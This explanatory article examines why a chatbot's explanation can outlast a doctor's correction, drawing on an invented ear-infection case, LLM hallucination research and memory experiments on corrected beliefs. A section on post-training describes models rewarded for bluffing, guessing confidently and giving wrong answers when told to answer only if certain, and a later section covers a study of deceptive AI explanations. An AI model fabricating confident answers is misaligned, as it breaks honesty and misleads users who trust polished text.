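# Why a chatbot's explanation can outlast a human expert's correction

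## The conflict between a chatbot's explanation and an expert's correction

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about health, law, science and politics for a very large number of people. They use large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Their answers usually include an explanation of why something is so. Sometimes a doctor, lawyer or scientist later tells the user that the explanation is wrong. Researchers study how this conflict affects the user's belief, and whether it matters that the belief came from a chatbot.

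In an invented case, a parent asks a chatbot at ten in the evening what to do for a four-year-old daughter who has had a mild earache on one side since the afternoon and has a temperature of 38.2 °C. The chatbot replies with several hundred words. It describes how fluid collects behind the eardrum and how bacteria grow in it, mentions that infection can spread to the bone behind the ear, names the usual drug, and concludes that the child needs antibiotics at once. The parent asks two more questions and gets two more full answers. The next morning a doctor looks into the ear and spends two minutes on advice. The doctor says that the infection is mild and that most clear up on their own, and tells the parent to give the girl something for the pain and come back if she is no better in two or three days.

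### Is the doctor right?

The chatbot was wrong that this girl "needs" antibiotics "at once", but less wrong than one might expect, because antibiotics would have been a defensible choice. *AOM Symptom Severity and Treatment Options*, from the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), covers acute otitis media (AOM), a middle-ear infection. For a child of two or older with mild pain for under 48 hours and a fever below 39 °C, it accepts either an antibiotic or "watchful waiting", which means pain relief and a follow-up within 48 to 72 hours, and which doctor and family choose together. Waiting is not an option if the pain or fever is severe, if the ear is discharging, or if a child under two has the infection in both ears.

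The trial evidence points the same way. Cochrane's *Antibiotics for acute middle ear infection (acute otitis media) in children*, which pooled 13 placebo-controlled trials with 3,401 children, found that antibiotics made no difference to pain at 24 hours. At two to three days, doctors had to treat 20 children for one to benefit, while one in every 14 treated children had vomiting, diarrhoea or a rash that they would not have had without antibiotics. The most alarming detail in the chatbot's reply, that infection can spread to the bone, is true, but *Watchful Waiting for Children With Acute Otitis Media* (Jenkins, Hersh and colleagues, 2025) found three such cases after 140,579 visits for ear infections in three US health systems.

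In the same study, clinicians prescribed an immediate antibiotic at 84.4% of those visits, so another doctor might easily have agreed with the chatbot. Not all trials favour waiting. Shahbaznejad, Talaei and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Watchful Waiting Approach vs. Antibiotic Therapy in Children*, randomly assigned 396 Iranian children with mild infections and found that 73% of those given antibiotics recovered, compared with 44% of those who waited. The AAP's guideline, *The diagnosis and management of acute otitis media* (2013), states that it is not intended to replace clinical judgment.

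Resisting an expert is an error only when the expert is right. A study that counts every refusal to follow a doctor as a failure measures deference, so researchers studying corrections have to establish the truth independently of what the expert says. A better standard is calibration, the match between how much people rely on a source and how often that source is right. Chatbots are sometimes right when the people around the user are wrong. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published by OpenAI, which has an interest in good stories about its product, describes a woman whose mother had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. ChatGPT suggested a blood-pressure emergency and a possible stroke, a blood-pressure reading supported this, and the mother went to hospital. How often chatbots outperform experts, and on which questions, is a separate empirical question.

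### How the two messages differ

Length is the easiest difference to measure. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns (2026) put 100 patient questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth website to two chatbots in May 2025. Gemini's answers averaged 889 words, ChatGPT's 477 and the physicians' 194. A doctor speaking for two minutes says perhaps 300 words, and some of those aren't part of the explanation.

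The chatbot's longer answer also gives more reasons. The parent in the example has read about the fluid, the bacteria, the bone and the drug, and each point seems to support the conclusion. The doctor gave one reason, that most mild infections clear up. Her best evidence came from looking at the eardrum, which the chatbot could not do, but she said almost nothing about it, and the parent has no way to judge what she saw. The chatbot's reply also addresses each worry the parent typed, whereas the doctor chose what to cover.

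Time also limits the doctor. General practitioners average 13.4 minutes a visit, according to the pooled studies in *Global health worker visit time variation*. *Time allocation in primary care office visits*, an analysis of 392 American visits filmed between 1998 and 2000, found a median of six topics per visit. The longest topic took about five minutes and the others 1.1 minutes each. Those recordings are old, but they suggest that two minutes on an earache is more time than most topics get.

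Parents can ask the doctor to explain, but few do. *Understanding the influence of parent-clinician communication on antibiotic prescribing for children* (Cabral, Horwood and colleagues, 2019) analysed 56 filmed consultations in England for children with coughs and related infections. When the clinician recommended a treatment, 77% of parents nodded or answered in a word or two, and 11% responded with a question. One question changed the plan. A GP had told a father that his daughter's ear infection would usually clear within five days and that antibiotics would not speed this up. The father asked what he should do if it had not cleared by then, and the GP wrote a prescription to hold in reserve. But the chance to ask is short and ends when the family leaves the room, whereas a chatbot is available at any hour. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day bring health questions to ChatGPT,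 and that seven in ten of its US health conversations take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm.

### How an LLM produces text, and why polish is a poor guide to truth

An LLM builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the question and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the formal version. For a question *x* and a reply *y* made of *n* tokens:

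P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

No term in this product represents whether a reply is true. True replies are more likely only to the extent that training has made them so, which it often has.

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers fit the model to the patterns of a huge body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that this stage produces errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. The proof compares generating text with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and shows that a model's error rate in generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that appear throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a fifth of those in the training text appear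 there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model can therefore write good prose even when its facts are wrong, because good prose is easy to learn from text and some facts are very hard to learn.

The later stage, post-training, refines the model and can reduce errors, but it can also reward bluffing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Developers also tune models on human ratings of their answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) predicts that models will drift towards detailed fabrication if the raters favour length and confidence over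 accuracy.

Plenty of text exists on ear infections, and much of it presumably reflects a practice of giving most children antibiotics straight away. A model can turn that common practice into a rule without inventing anything, so the ear-infection answer probably arose in a more ordinary way than an invented birthday does.

Readers can be taken in by a chatbot's explanation because they treat detail and polish as signs of truth. A person usually has to know a subject, or work at faking it, to give a detailed and orderly account. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) cites reality monitoring, a theory from research on lying that links truthful statements to rich sensory detail. Readers also rely on processing fluency, how easy a text feels to take in, which *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) describes as a common cue to truth. An LLM can easily produce detailed, polished text whether or not the explanation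 is correct.

A study of a freelancing platform shows how AI can weaken such a cue. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after the platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters, the correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead. In science the cue seems to have reversed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers written without an LLM, but with lower assessments of merit in papers written with one. Employers and journal reviewers are practised readers with more evidence to fall back on than a parent consulting a chatbot at ten in the evening.

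Direct tests on readers are smaller. The 81 participants in *Beyond "Made with AI"* gave fluent falsehoods an average score of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference well within what chance could produce. The study did not find that readers could tell the two apart, but with a sample this modest, that does not prove they can't. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators caught fewer chatbot errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent.

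Chatbot prose should be called "fluent" with some care, because the usual formula rates it as hard to read. Burns scored the answers for reading ease, where higher is easier, and the physicians scored 51.9, ChatGPT 45.8 and Gemini 39.9. The formula counts only syllables, words and sentences, so it doesn't measure headings, ordering or a confident tone. Tone may matter a good deal. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found more rhetorical force in LLM texts than in either of two sets of human texts, without a matching increase in signs of real engagement with uncertainty.

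### Three claims that need different evidence

"The chatbot beat the doctor" could mean three things. The persuasion claim is that a chatbot's explanation persuades people more when they first hear it than another source's would. The persistence claim is that people still hold the resulting belief after a later correction. The return claim is that people go back to the chatbot after the correction and it persuades them again. Experimenters have tested persuasion far more than persistence or return, and a result for one claim doesn't show whether the others are true.

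Most of these studies measure belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Parents might rate the statement "this child needs antibiotics today", where 0 means certainly false and 100 means certainly true. To test persuasion, a researcher randomly assigns parents to read either the chatbot's explanation or something else, then compares the groups' ratings. If the control group reads about an unrelated topic, the study can show whether the chatbot persuades at all. To show that it persuades *more* than a doctor or a leaflet, researchers need a group that gets the same advice from a doctor or a leaflet.

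Testing whether a false belief from a chatbot persists requires ratings of that belief before and after a correction, and a second group whose false belief came from elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone's belief starts at 50. The chatbot raises its readers to 80, and a leaflet with the same false advice raises its readers to 65. Then a doctor corrects both groups, and they fall to 60 and 55. The doctor removed two-thirds of the increase in each group, 20 of 30 points for the chatbot and 10 of 15 for the leaflet. The chatbot's readers end up further from the truth only because their belief had risen more to begin with, so their higher final rating doesn't show that the belief was harder to correct.

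False information from any source normally keeps some influence after it is corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect when the information still shapes the reasoning of people who know it was retracted. To measure the remaining influence properly, a study also needs a group that never received the false advice. It needs another group that received the advice but no correction, to separate the effect of the correction from ordinary forgetting.

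To test whether going back to the chatbot weakens a doctor's correction, a study has to let parents use the chatbot after the doctor corrects them, record who goes back and what they read, and then take another rating. Counting visits isn't enough, because the chatbot may agree with the doctor's advice when a parent types it in, and that would reinforce the correction. The strongest design randomly assigns which corrected parents can use the chatbot.

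### Reading the numbers

The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points. In *Watchful Waiting Compared With Immediate Antibiotics*, a randomised trial among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children in Australia, the infection had resolved by day seven in 53.8% of those who waited and 60.2% of those who took antibiotics at once. The gap is 6.4 percentage points, or about 11% of the antibiotic group's rate. Persuasion studies often report movement on the 0-100 scale in percentage points too. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten went from 0 to 100 and nobody else moved.

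Cohen's d allows comparison of differences measured on unlike scales by dividing the gap between two groups by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Burns, ChatGPT's answers were 283 words longer than the physicians', and the spread was about 112 words, so d is about 2.5, well above the threshold for a large difference. For reading ease, the gap was 6.1 points and the spread about 13.2, so d is 0.46. The same gap gives a larger d when scores vary less. A 10-point change in belief is a d of 0.4 among parents whose ratings have a spread of 25 points, but 0.8 if the spread is 12.5 points.

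Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated plan, with their hypotheses, sample size and analysis, before they collect data. An experiment on the ear-infection case could measure the parent's belief straight after the doctor's advice, belief a week later, trust in the doctor, or whether the parent filled a prescription. Without a plan on file, a researcher could report whichever of these outcomes favoured the chatbot, and readers would have no way to tell.

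## Memory experiments on why corrected beliefs persist

Psychologists were studying corrected beliefs decades before people could ask chatbots about their health. They usually give people a false claim, retract it, and check whether people still use it in their reasoning. Participants couldn't go back to the source and ask again, so the results bear only on the claim that beliefs persist after correction.

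### The warehouse fire

The standard reference is a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, who adapted a story that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had used in 1988. They had already described the method in two shorter conference papers, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992) and *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), and the figures here come from the conference papers. University of Michigan students read a booklet of short messages about a fire in a stationery warehouse.

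In the fourth message, a fire captain suggests that the fire began with a short circuit in a closet. In the fifth, a police investigator reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The next few messages mention thick, oily smoke, several explosions, and two firefighters in hospital after breathing toxic fumes. The investigator then reports that the closet had actually been empty. The remaining messages report that the storage hall contained paper, envelopes and photocopiers, and that the fire is out.

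After reading, the students wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts from the story, and ten required inferences, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" and "For what reason might an insurance claim be refused?" The last two were about whether the students had noticed a correction. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the inferences that relied on the paint, the gas or careless storage. None of the inference questions asked whether the closet held paint, so a student could use the paint in an answer without noticing any contradiction.

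In the 1992 experiment, students who never read about the paint gave 1.3 such answers on average. Those who read about it and were corrected late in the story gave 3.5, although all of them remembered the correction. Those who were corrected on the very next page gave 4.0. This last group had hardly any time to draw conclusions from the paint before the correction, so they must have drawn them after they knew it was not there. That counts against an older theory, which held that people draw conclusions from a false claim and then fail to track them all down once they learn it is false.

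The 1993 paper shows what makes a claim stick. Some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this, but they almost never used it to explain the fire. A second experiment, with 81 students, varied what came with the correction:

| What the students read | Inferences relying on paint and gas | Inferences pointing to arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
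| Paint, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint, then "the closet was empty", then petrol-soaked rags | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| No paint at any point, petrol-soaked rags | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The correction alone had almost no effect. Students who were given another cause to replace the paint gave nearly as few answers based on the paint as people who had never read about it. They still mentioned the paint and cylinders about as often as the other groups, so the new cause changed what they inferred more than what came to mind.

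The groups had only about 20 students each, and the story itself may have given them reason to doubt the correction. Oily smoke and explosions are odd in a building full of paper, so a careful reader could decide that the investigator's first message was right and the second was a mistake or a cover-up. In 2010, two other psychologists, Guillory and Geraci, asked people why they thought a retraction had appeared. A substantial minority suspected a cover-up, and those people relied more on the original claim. Some continued influence is therefore ordinary doubt about the correction. Doubt probably doesn't account for all of it, because when students in the 1993 paper's first experiment were asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% named the paint and gas.

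### A gap in the story, or a correction that doesn't come to mind

The continued influence effect has two main explanations, which could both be true. The first is that readers build a mental model of the event in which one thing causes the next: the wiring sparks, the paint catches, the gas explodes, and the fumes spread. Without the paint, readers can't explain why the fire was so fierce, and many people would rather keep a complete story that is partly false than accept a true one that is incomplete. If this is right, only telling people that the detail is wrong should do little, even if they remember the correction perfectly, and a correction that offers another cause should do much more.

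The second explanation is that people store both the claim and the correction. A question about explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, while recalling that the police withdrew the report takes effort and sometimes fails. A bare "that is wrong" could then work well if people remember it at the right moment. It should work less well when people are tired or much time has passed, and better when something ties it firmly to the claim. Offering another cause would help mainly by giving people something else to recall.

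The fire experiments support the first explanation. In the 1993 paper, 95% of the students who were given only the correction remembered it, compared with 75% of those who were also told about the rags, yet the students told about the rags relied on the paint much less. This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because it is easier to recall a correction in response to a question about it than to think of it unprompted.

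In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to separate the two. Their 435 participants read about a waterworks that had shut down after fish died. One source blamed a company's chemicals and another withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger, and some participants learned who was speaking just before each statement, others only afterwards. Credibility mattered only when participants knew it beforehand. They then relied more on the false claim if the accuser was credible, and less if the corrector was. If the problem were purely one of recall, learning about the sources later but before the final questions should also have helped. Participants' understanding of the event just after the retraction also predicted their later reliance on the claim, with a correlation of .57, but both measures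 were based on agreement with the original accusation, so some correlation was inevitable.

Recall also seems to play a part. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study from 2026, found that a correction worked better when it explicitly reminded readers of the original claim, and that the reminder also helped them remember the correction. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people warned in detail beforehand that false claims can keep influencing them after a correction relied less on the false claim, but still relied on it.

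The effect is less dependable when the false claim doesn't explain anything. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence on whether retracted allegations continue to affect people's impressions of a person, and suggests that an allegation may need to fit with what else people know about the person to have this effect. An account of why a child's ear hurts has causes and effects that fit together, as the fire story does.

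### Beliefs that people have explained to themselves

The experiments closest to the chatbot problem are older than the warehouse fire experiments. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford students the files of a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. The successful firefighter liked risks in half the booklets and was the more cautious of the two in the other half. The students wrote a page explaining the link they had found between risk-taking and success. The experimenters then told most of them that the evidence was made up, that other students had received the opposite evidence, and that nobody running the study knew the true relationship.

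The students understood this, but it hardly changed their minds. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker still thought that risk-takers make better firefighters, and those who had read about a cautious one still leaned toward the opposite view. Their beliefs weakened slightly, but by no more than chance could produce. One student warned the experimenters that the study would fail because nobody could believe the opposite.

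A second experiment tested whether writing the explanation mattered. Sixty students read the files. Some wrote an explanation of them, and some later learned that the files were fictitious. All of them then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would pick the risky option in five new problems. The two versions of the story produced estimates 80.6 percentage points apart among students who never learned that the files were fake. The gap was 36.0 points among those who learned it without having written an explanation, and 67.6 points among those who had written one first. Explaining the evidence raised the share of the gap that survived the correction from 45% to 84%.

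Each group had only ten students. The effect of explaining was not significant on one of the three measures, but it was significant when Anderson and colleagues combined all three. They argue that an explanation soon stops depending on the evidence that prompted it. A student who has worked out that firefighters must brave danger to save lives still has that reason after learning that the files were fake. In the first experiment, beliefs lasted best among students who had written down a general reason like this, and less well among those who had only restated the files' contents. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment but was too weak to count as evidence.

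Keeping the belief could have been reasonable. The experimenters withdrew the evidence without saying that the conclusion was false, and a student might have thought of a good reason that didn't depend on the files. Anderson and colleagues accept this, but point out that the same procedure led students to opposite conclusions equally easily, and both can't be right. A doctor who says "she doesn't need antibiotics" goes further than the experimenters did, because that statement denies the conclusion itself.

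The students also wrote their explanations, whereas a chatbot's user reads one. That difference could matter a good deal. Chan, Jones and colleagues pooled 52 samples in *Debunking* (2017) and found that false beliefs survived correction better when people had come up with supporting reasons themselves. A parent who asks follow-up questions or explains the chatbot's reasoning to a partner comes up with some of those reasons, while one who skims the answer comes up with very few.

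Two remedies from this research look promising. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave people false scores on a task of spotting genuine suicide notes. People still believed they were good or bad at the task after learning that the scores were fake, but the belief generally disappeared when the experimenters also explained how such beliefs persist. Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people to explain why the opposite might be true. A follow-up to the firefighter study, *Argument Availability as a Mediator of Social Theory Perseverance*, fits that idea, because the beliefs people kept were related to which side's arguments came to mind more easily.

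### Repetition and ease of reading

People also tend to believe a statement more when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a 1977 study by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, students rated plausible trivia statements on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. Their average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues found a close to medium effect, with a *d* of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) note in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* that knowing the subject doesn't reliably protect people from it.

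The usual explanation is processing fluency, meaning that a familiar sentence is easier to take in and so seems more true. Reber and Schwarz tested this in 1999 without repeating any statements. They printed statements in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people judged the easy-to-read ones true slightly more often.

These effects are real, but they are a fairly weak guide to how a chatbot's explanation affects belief. The experiments mostly used single sentences on topics where people had no strong views and nothing at stake, and the effect was small, at half a point on a seven-point scale. They also measured belief without a later correction, so they can only explain why people might at first find a smooth, repetitive answer somewhat more believable.

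### How well corrections work on average

Several meta-analyses of correction experiments have reached very different estimates of how much influence misinformation keeps after it is corrected. In *Debunking*, corrections had a very large effect (*d* = 1.14 to 1.33), but the misinformation's remaining influence was also large (*d* = 0.75 to 1.06). Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and found far less remaining influence, a correlation of .05 (*d* of about 0.1) that was only just statistically significant.

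Both analyses found that corrections work but don't fully remove the false claim's influence. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections were less effective when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had encountered it several times, and when the correction came after a delay.

How well a correction works also depends on the subject. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found an average correlation of .35 between receiving a correction and believing the truth, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.75. The correlation was .27 for health claims and .15 for political ones. It was .48 for claims that researchers had invented, but only .14 for claims already in circulation. Laboratory studies that use invented stories may therefore overstate how well corrections work in daily life.

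A later meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín (2023) found that correcting false claims about science had an average effect of *d* = 0.11, after they fixed some coding errors. This was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this apparent failure to the way the analysis combined two different quantities. Some studies measured how far a correction reduced a false belief, which counted as positive, while others measured how much of the belief remained, which counted as negative. In the invented case where a chatbot raised a parent's belief from 50 to 80 and the doctor brought it down to 60, the reduction is +20 and the remainder is −10. Their average, 5, measures neither how far the belief fell nor how much of it remained.

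In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) used the same data to estimate the two effects separately, and got a *d* of 0.48 for the correction and −0.39 for the false belief that remained. He told readers not to quote either figure because the underlying studies were too different to average. Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied that they had never said corrections have no effect, and estimated that effect at 0.39. They had combined the two measures partly because studies in which corrections failed and studies in which false beliefs faded both seemed to be missing from the published record. If so, the published results exaggerate both how well corrections work and how persistent false beliefs are.

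The evidence on how long a correction lasts is also divided. Porter and Wood reported in 2021 that most effects of fact-checks in four countries were still detectable more than two weeks later. Carey and colleagues found in 2022 that the benefit of fact-checks about COVID-19 did not last in the United States, Britain and Canada. A correction can evidently wear off within weeks, but nobody has a general rate of decay to apply to a new case.

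### Why the backfire effect mostly disappeared

Wood and Porter tested corrections on dozens of politically charged issues with thousands of people. As Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, the corrections generally moved beliefs towards the facts and rarely backfired. The once-common claim that correcting people makes them believe the falsehood more came largely from an earlier paper by Nyhan and Reifler (2010). In that paper, American conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became surer that it had, and those who read that the Bush tax cuts had not raised government revenue became surer that they had. These backfires came from one political subgroup on two issues, and findings of that sort often fail to hold up in larger samples.

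A second version of the theory was based on familiarity. A correction usually repeats the false claim, which might make the claim feel truer, as in the illusory truth experiments. The eye-movement study is evidence against this, because reminding readers of the false claim made the correction more effective. Seeing the claim and its correction together probably helps people notice the conflict.

Backfire may still happen when the argument is about values. Wise and colleagues had 336 people discuss US defence spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but framed them differently, and some people whose politics clashed with the framing came to hold their original position more strongly. The study was small and exploratory, and it tested persuasion rather than factual correction. A parent who hears that an ear infection is mild has less reason to feel under attack than someone whose politics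 are being challenged.

### Who makes a good corrector

A source can be credible because it knows the subject (expertise) or because it is willing to say what it believes to be true (trustworthiness). In 2013 Guillory and Geraci gave people a story about a politician taking a bribe and varied who denied it. The denial was more effective when it came from a trustworthy source, but not when it came from an expert one. However, the expert sources included the politician himself and his campaign manager, who knew a lot about the events but had a strong motive to lie.

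In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) repeated the test with better-chosen sources and a range of stories. They again found that a source's trustworthiness mattered but its expertise did not. Corrections from untrustworthy sources had no effect. The false claim still influenced people substantially even when they rated the correction as highly credible, so distrust of the corrector can't be the whole cause. The first experiment had only 53 students, enough to detect an effect as large as the one Guillory and Geraci had found for credibility, but it could easily have missed a smaller benefit of expertise.

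However, in a preregistered experiment on scientific claims, *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, both expertise and integrity made corrections more effective. Perhaps expertise matters more for technical questions, such as what an eardrum examination shows, than for questions any witness could answer, such as whether a politician took a bribe. But in Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, the corrector's credibility made no significant difference, while corrections from the source of the original false claim were especially effective.

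The wording of a correction seems to matter little. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compared formats in four experiments and found that they made little difference. *You're definitely wrong, maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) likewise found that the style of corrections on social media had minimal effect. These results are in slight tension with the fire experiments, but offering a different cause changes the content of a correction, which making it politer or longer need not do.

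### What this predicts for the ear infection

The memory experiments suggest that the doctor's advice will mostly work. The parent's confidence that the girl needs antibiotics should fall, and it is very unlikely to rise. Some of the chatbot's influence should remain, partly because a night passed before the correction and partly because three separate answers supported the same conclusion. None of the experiments used a chatbot, so they can't show whether the parent's belief is any harder to correct than the same belief from a leaflet.

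That influence may not show if someone asks the parent whether the girl needs antibiotics. The fire experiments suggest that it is more likely to show in answers to less direct questions. If the girl wakes at two in the morning crying and hot, the parent will want to know why, and can fall back on the chatbot's explanation that bacteria are multiplying behind the eardrum and could reach the bone. The doctor said that most mild infections clear up on their own, which tells the parent what will probably happen but not why. That makes her correction more like "the closet was empty" than like the petrol-soaked rags. She could supply the missing cause in a sentence or two by saying that the body's own defences usually beat the infection within a few days, and that pressure behind the eardrum causes the pain, which a painkiller can ease until then.

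The comparison with the fire isn't exact, because most of what the chatbot said was true. The doctor has to correct only the last step, from "bacteria" to "antibiotics at once". That might make her job easier, since she doesn't have to replace the whole explanation, but it might also make it harder, because each true detail the parent remembers still seems to support giving the drug.

The parent's trust should help the doctor if the parent believes she is giving her honest opinion. A parent who suspects that she is trying to save money or hurry to the next patient has a reason to discount what she says, and her medical training may not make up for that suspicion. The firefighter experiments suggest that a parent who has already argued for antibiotics to a partner will be harder to persuade. The doctor could then try the remedy that Anderson and colleagues proposed and ask the parent to explain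 why waiting two days might be better.

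## Experiments that change one feature of the AI's message at a time

The memory experiments gave everyone in a group the same written story. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, and that reply might persuade because of its length, its facts, its fit to what the person typed, or the person's knowledge that a machine wrote it. Researchers have tried to find out which of these features matter by changing one at a time. Their results mostly concern whether chatbots persuade, because the experiments did not correct people afterwards.

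### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Much of this work builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024. Each of their 2,190 participants described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. An OpenAI model from the GPT-4 family condensed each account into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then discussed their theory with the AI, which had been given their reasons and instructed to argue against them. Others talked to the AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rated their statement again.

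Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A follow-up paper, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), reports effects of *d* = 0.79 and 1.15 for the original experiments. Earlier corrections of conspiracy theories usually had much smaller effects.

In this experiment, the AI had the doctor's role, correcting a false belief that participants already held. The experiment shows that a chatbot's explanation can shift a firmly held belief, but it couldn't show why, because any of several features could have caused the shift. The replies were long, polite, full of facts and tailored to each participant, and the researchers had described the AI as neutral.

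### An explanation compared with a bare verdict

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what an explanation adds to an AI's verdict. They had 589 people judge 20 news headlines each, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI gave its verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could revise the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, such as "This is false". Others also saw a reason, written by GPT-3, an early LLM.

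A wrong verdict changed people's beliefs even without an explanation. The researchers estimated that it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72, so the verdict alone produced about 70% of the combined effect in both cases.

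An explanation's logic also affected belief, at least for false headlines. The researchers sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. "She needs antibiotics because every ear infection needs them" would pass this test despite its false premise, while "She needs antibiotics because the ear is connected to the throat" would fail despite its true one. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after explanations that failed than after those that passed, about as much as explaining had added on average. The difference was not reliable for true headlines.

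People who trusted AI gave more weight to its verdicts when it gave no explanation, but their trust did not make its explanations more effective. People who scored high on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably harder to mislead. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation of it, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew.

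Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did. They hadn't preregistered that comparison, and the difference may have arisen because they counted any movement in a rating. Someone who has already judged a headline correctly has less room to move when the AI agrees. The researchers also generated several explanations for each headline and kept the ones that scored best for relevance and lack of repetition, so participants saw a favourable selection.

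### Taking the conversation apart

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues repeated their conspiracy conversation with 2,193 people, removing possible causes of its effect one at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second GPT-5.2. The last column of the table is adjusted for small differences in the groups' initial belief, so it doesn't exactly match the difference between the raw figures. A plus sign means belief fell further than in the standard conversation.

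| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) | Difference from standard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment:** standard conversation | 10.9 | |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to +4.9) |
| AI had instructions to be brief | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to +6.9) |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to +4.9) |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to +2.5) |
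| AI had instructions to use no facts or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| **Second experiment:** standard conversation | 14.6 | |
| Participants read one tailored message | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to +0.1) |
| Participants discussed something unrelated | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

Taking away the facts removed about two-thirds of the effect. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the 9/11 attacks.

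This looks different from the headline experiment, where a bare verdict produced most of the effect. That is probably because few people have a settled view about a random headline, so an AI's verdict is the best information they have. Participants in *Just the Facts* initially rated their belief at about 81 out of 100 and had reasons for it. A parent who has never thought about ear infections is more like the headline readers when the chatbot first answers, but has become more like the conspiracy believers by the time the doctor disagrees.

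The brief version cut the AI's text from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its factual claims from 26.2 to 17.7. The shorter replies contained more claims per hundred words, about 3.0 compared with 2.1, because the model had kept most of its evidence and dropped much of the friendly talk. The version instructed to inform also lost much of its warmth, again with no visible loss of effect. A doctor could say 588 words in about four minutes, so the amount of evidence that worked here isn't far beyond what a person could say.

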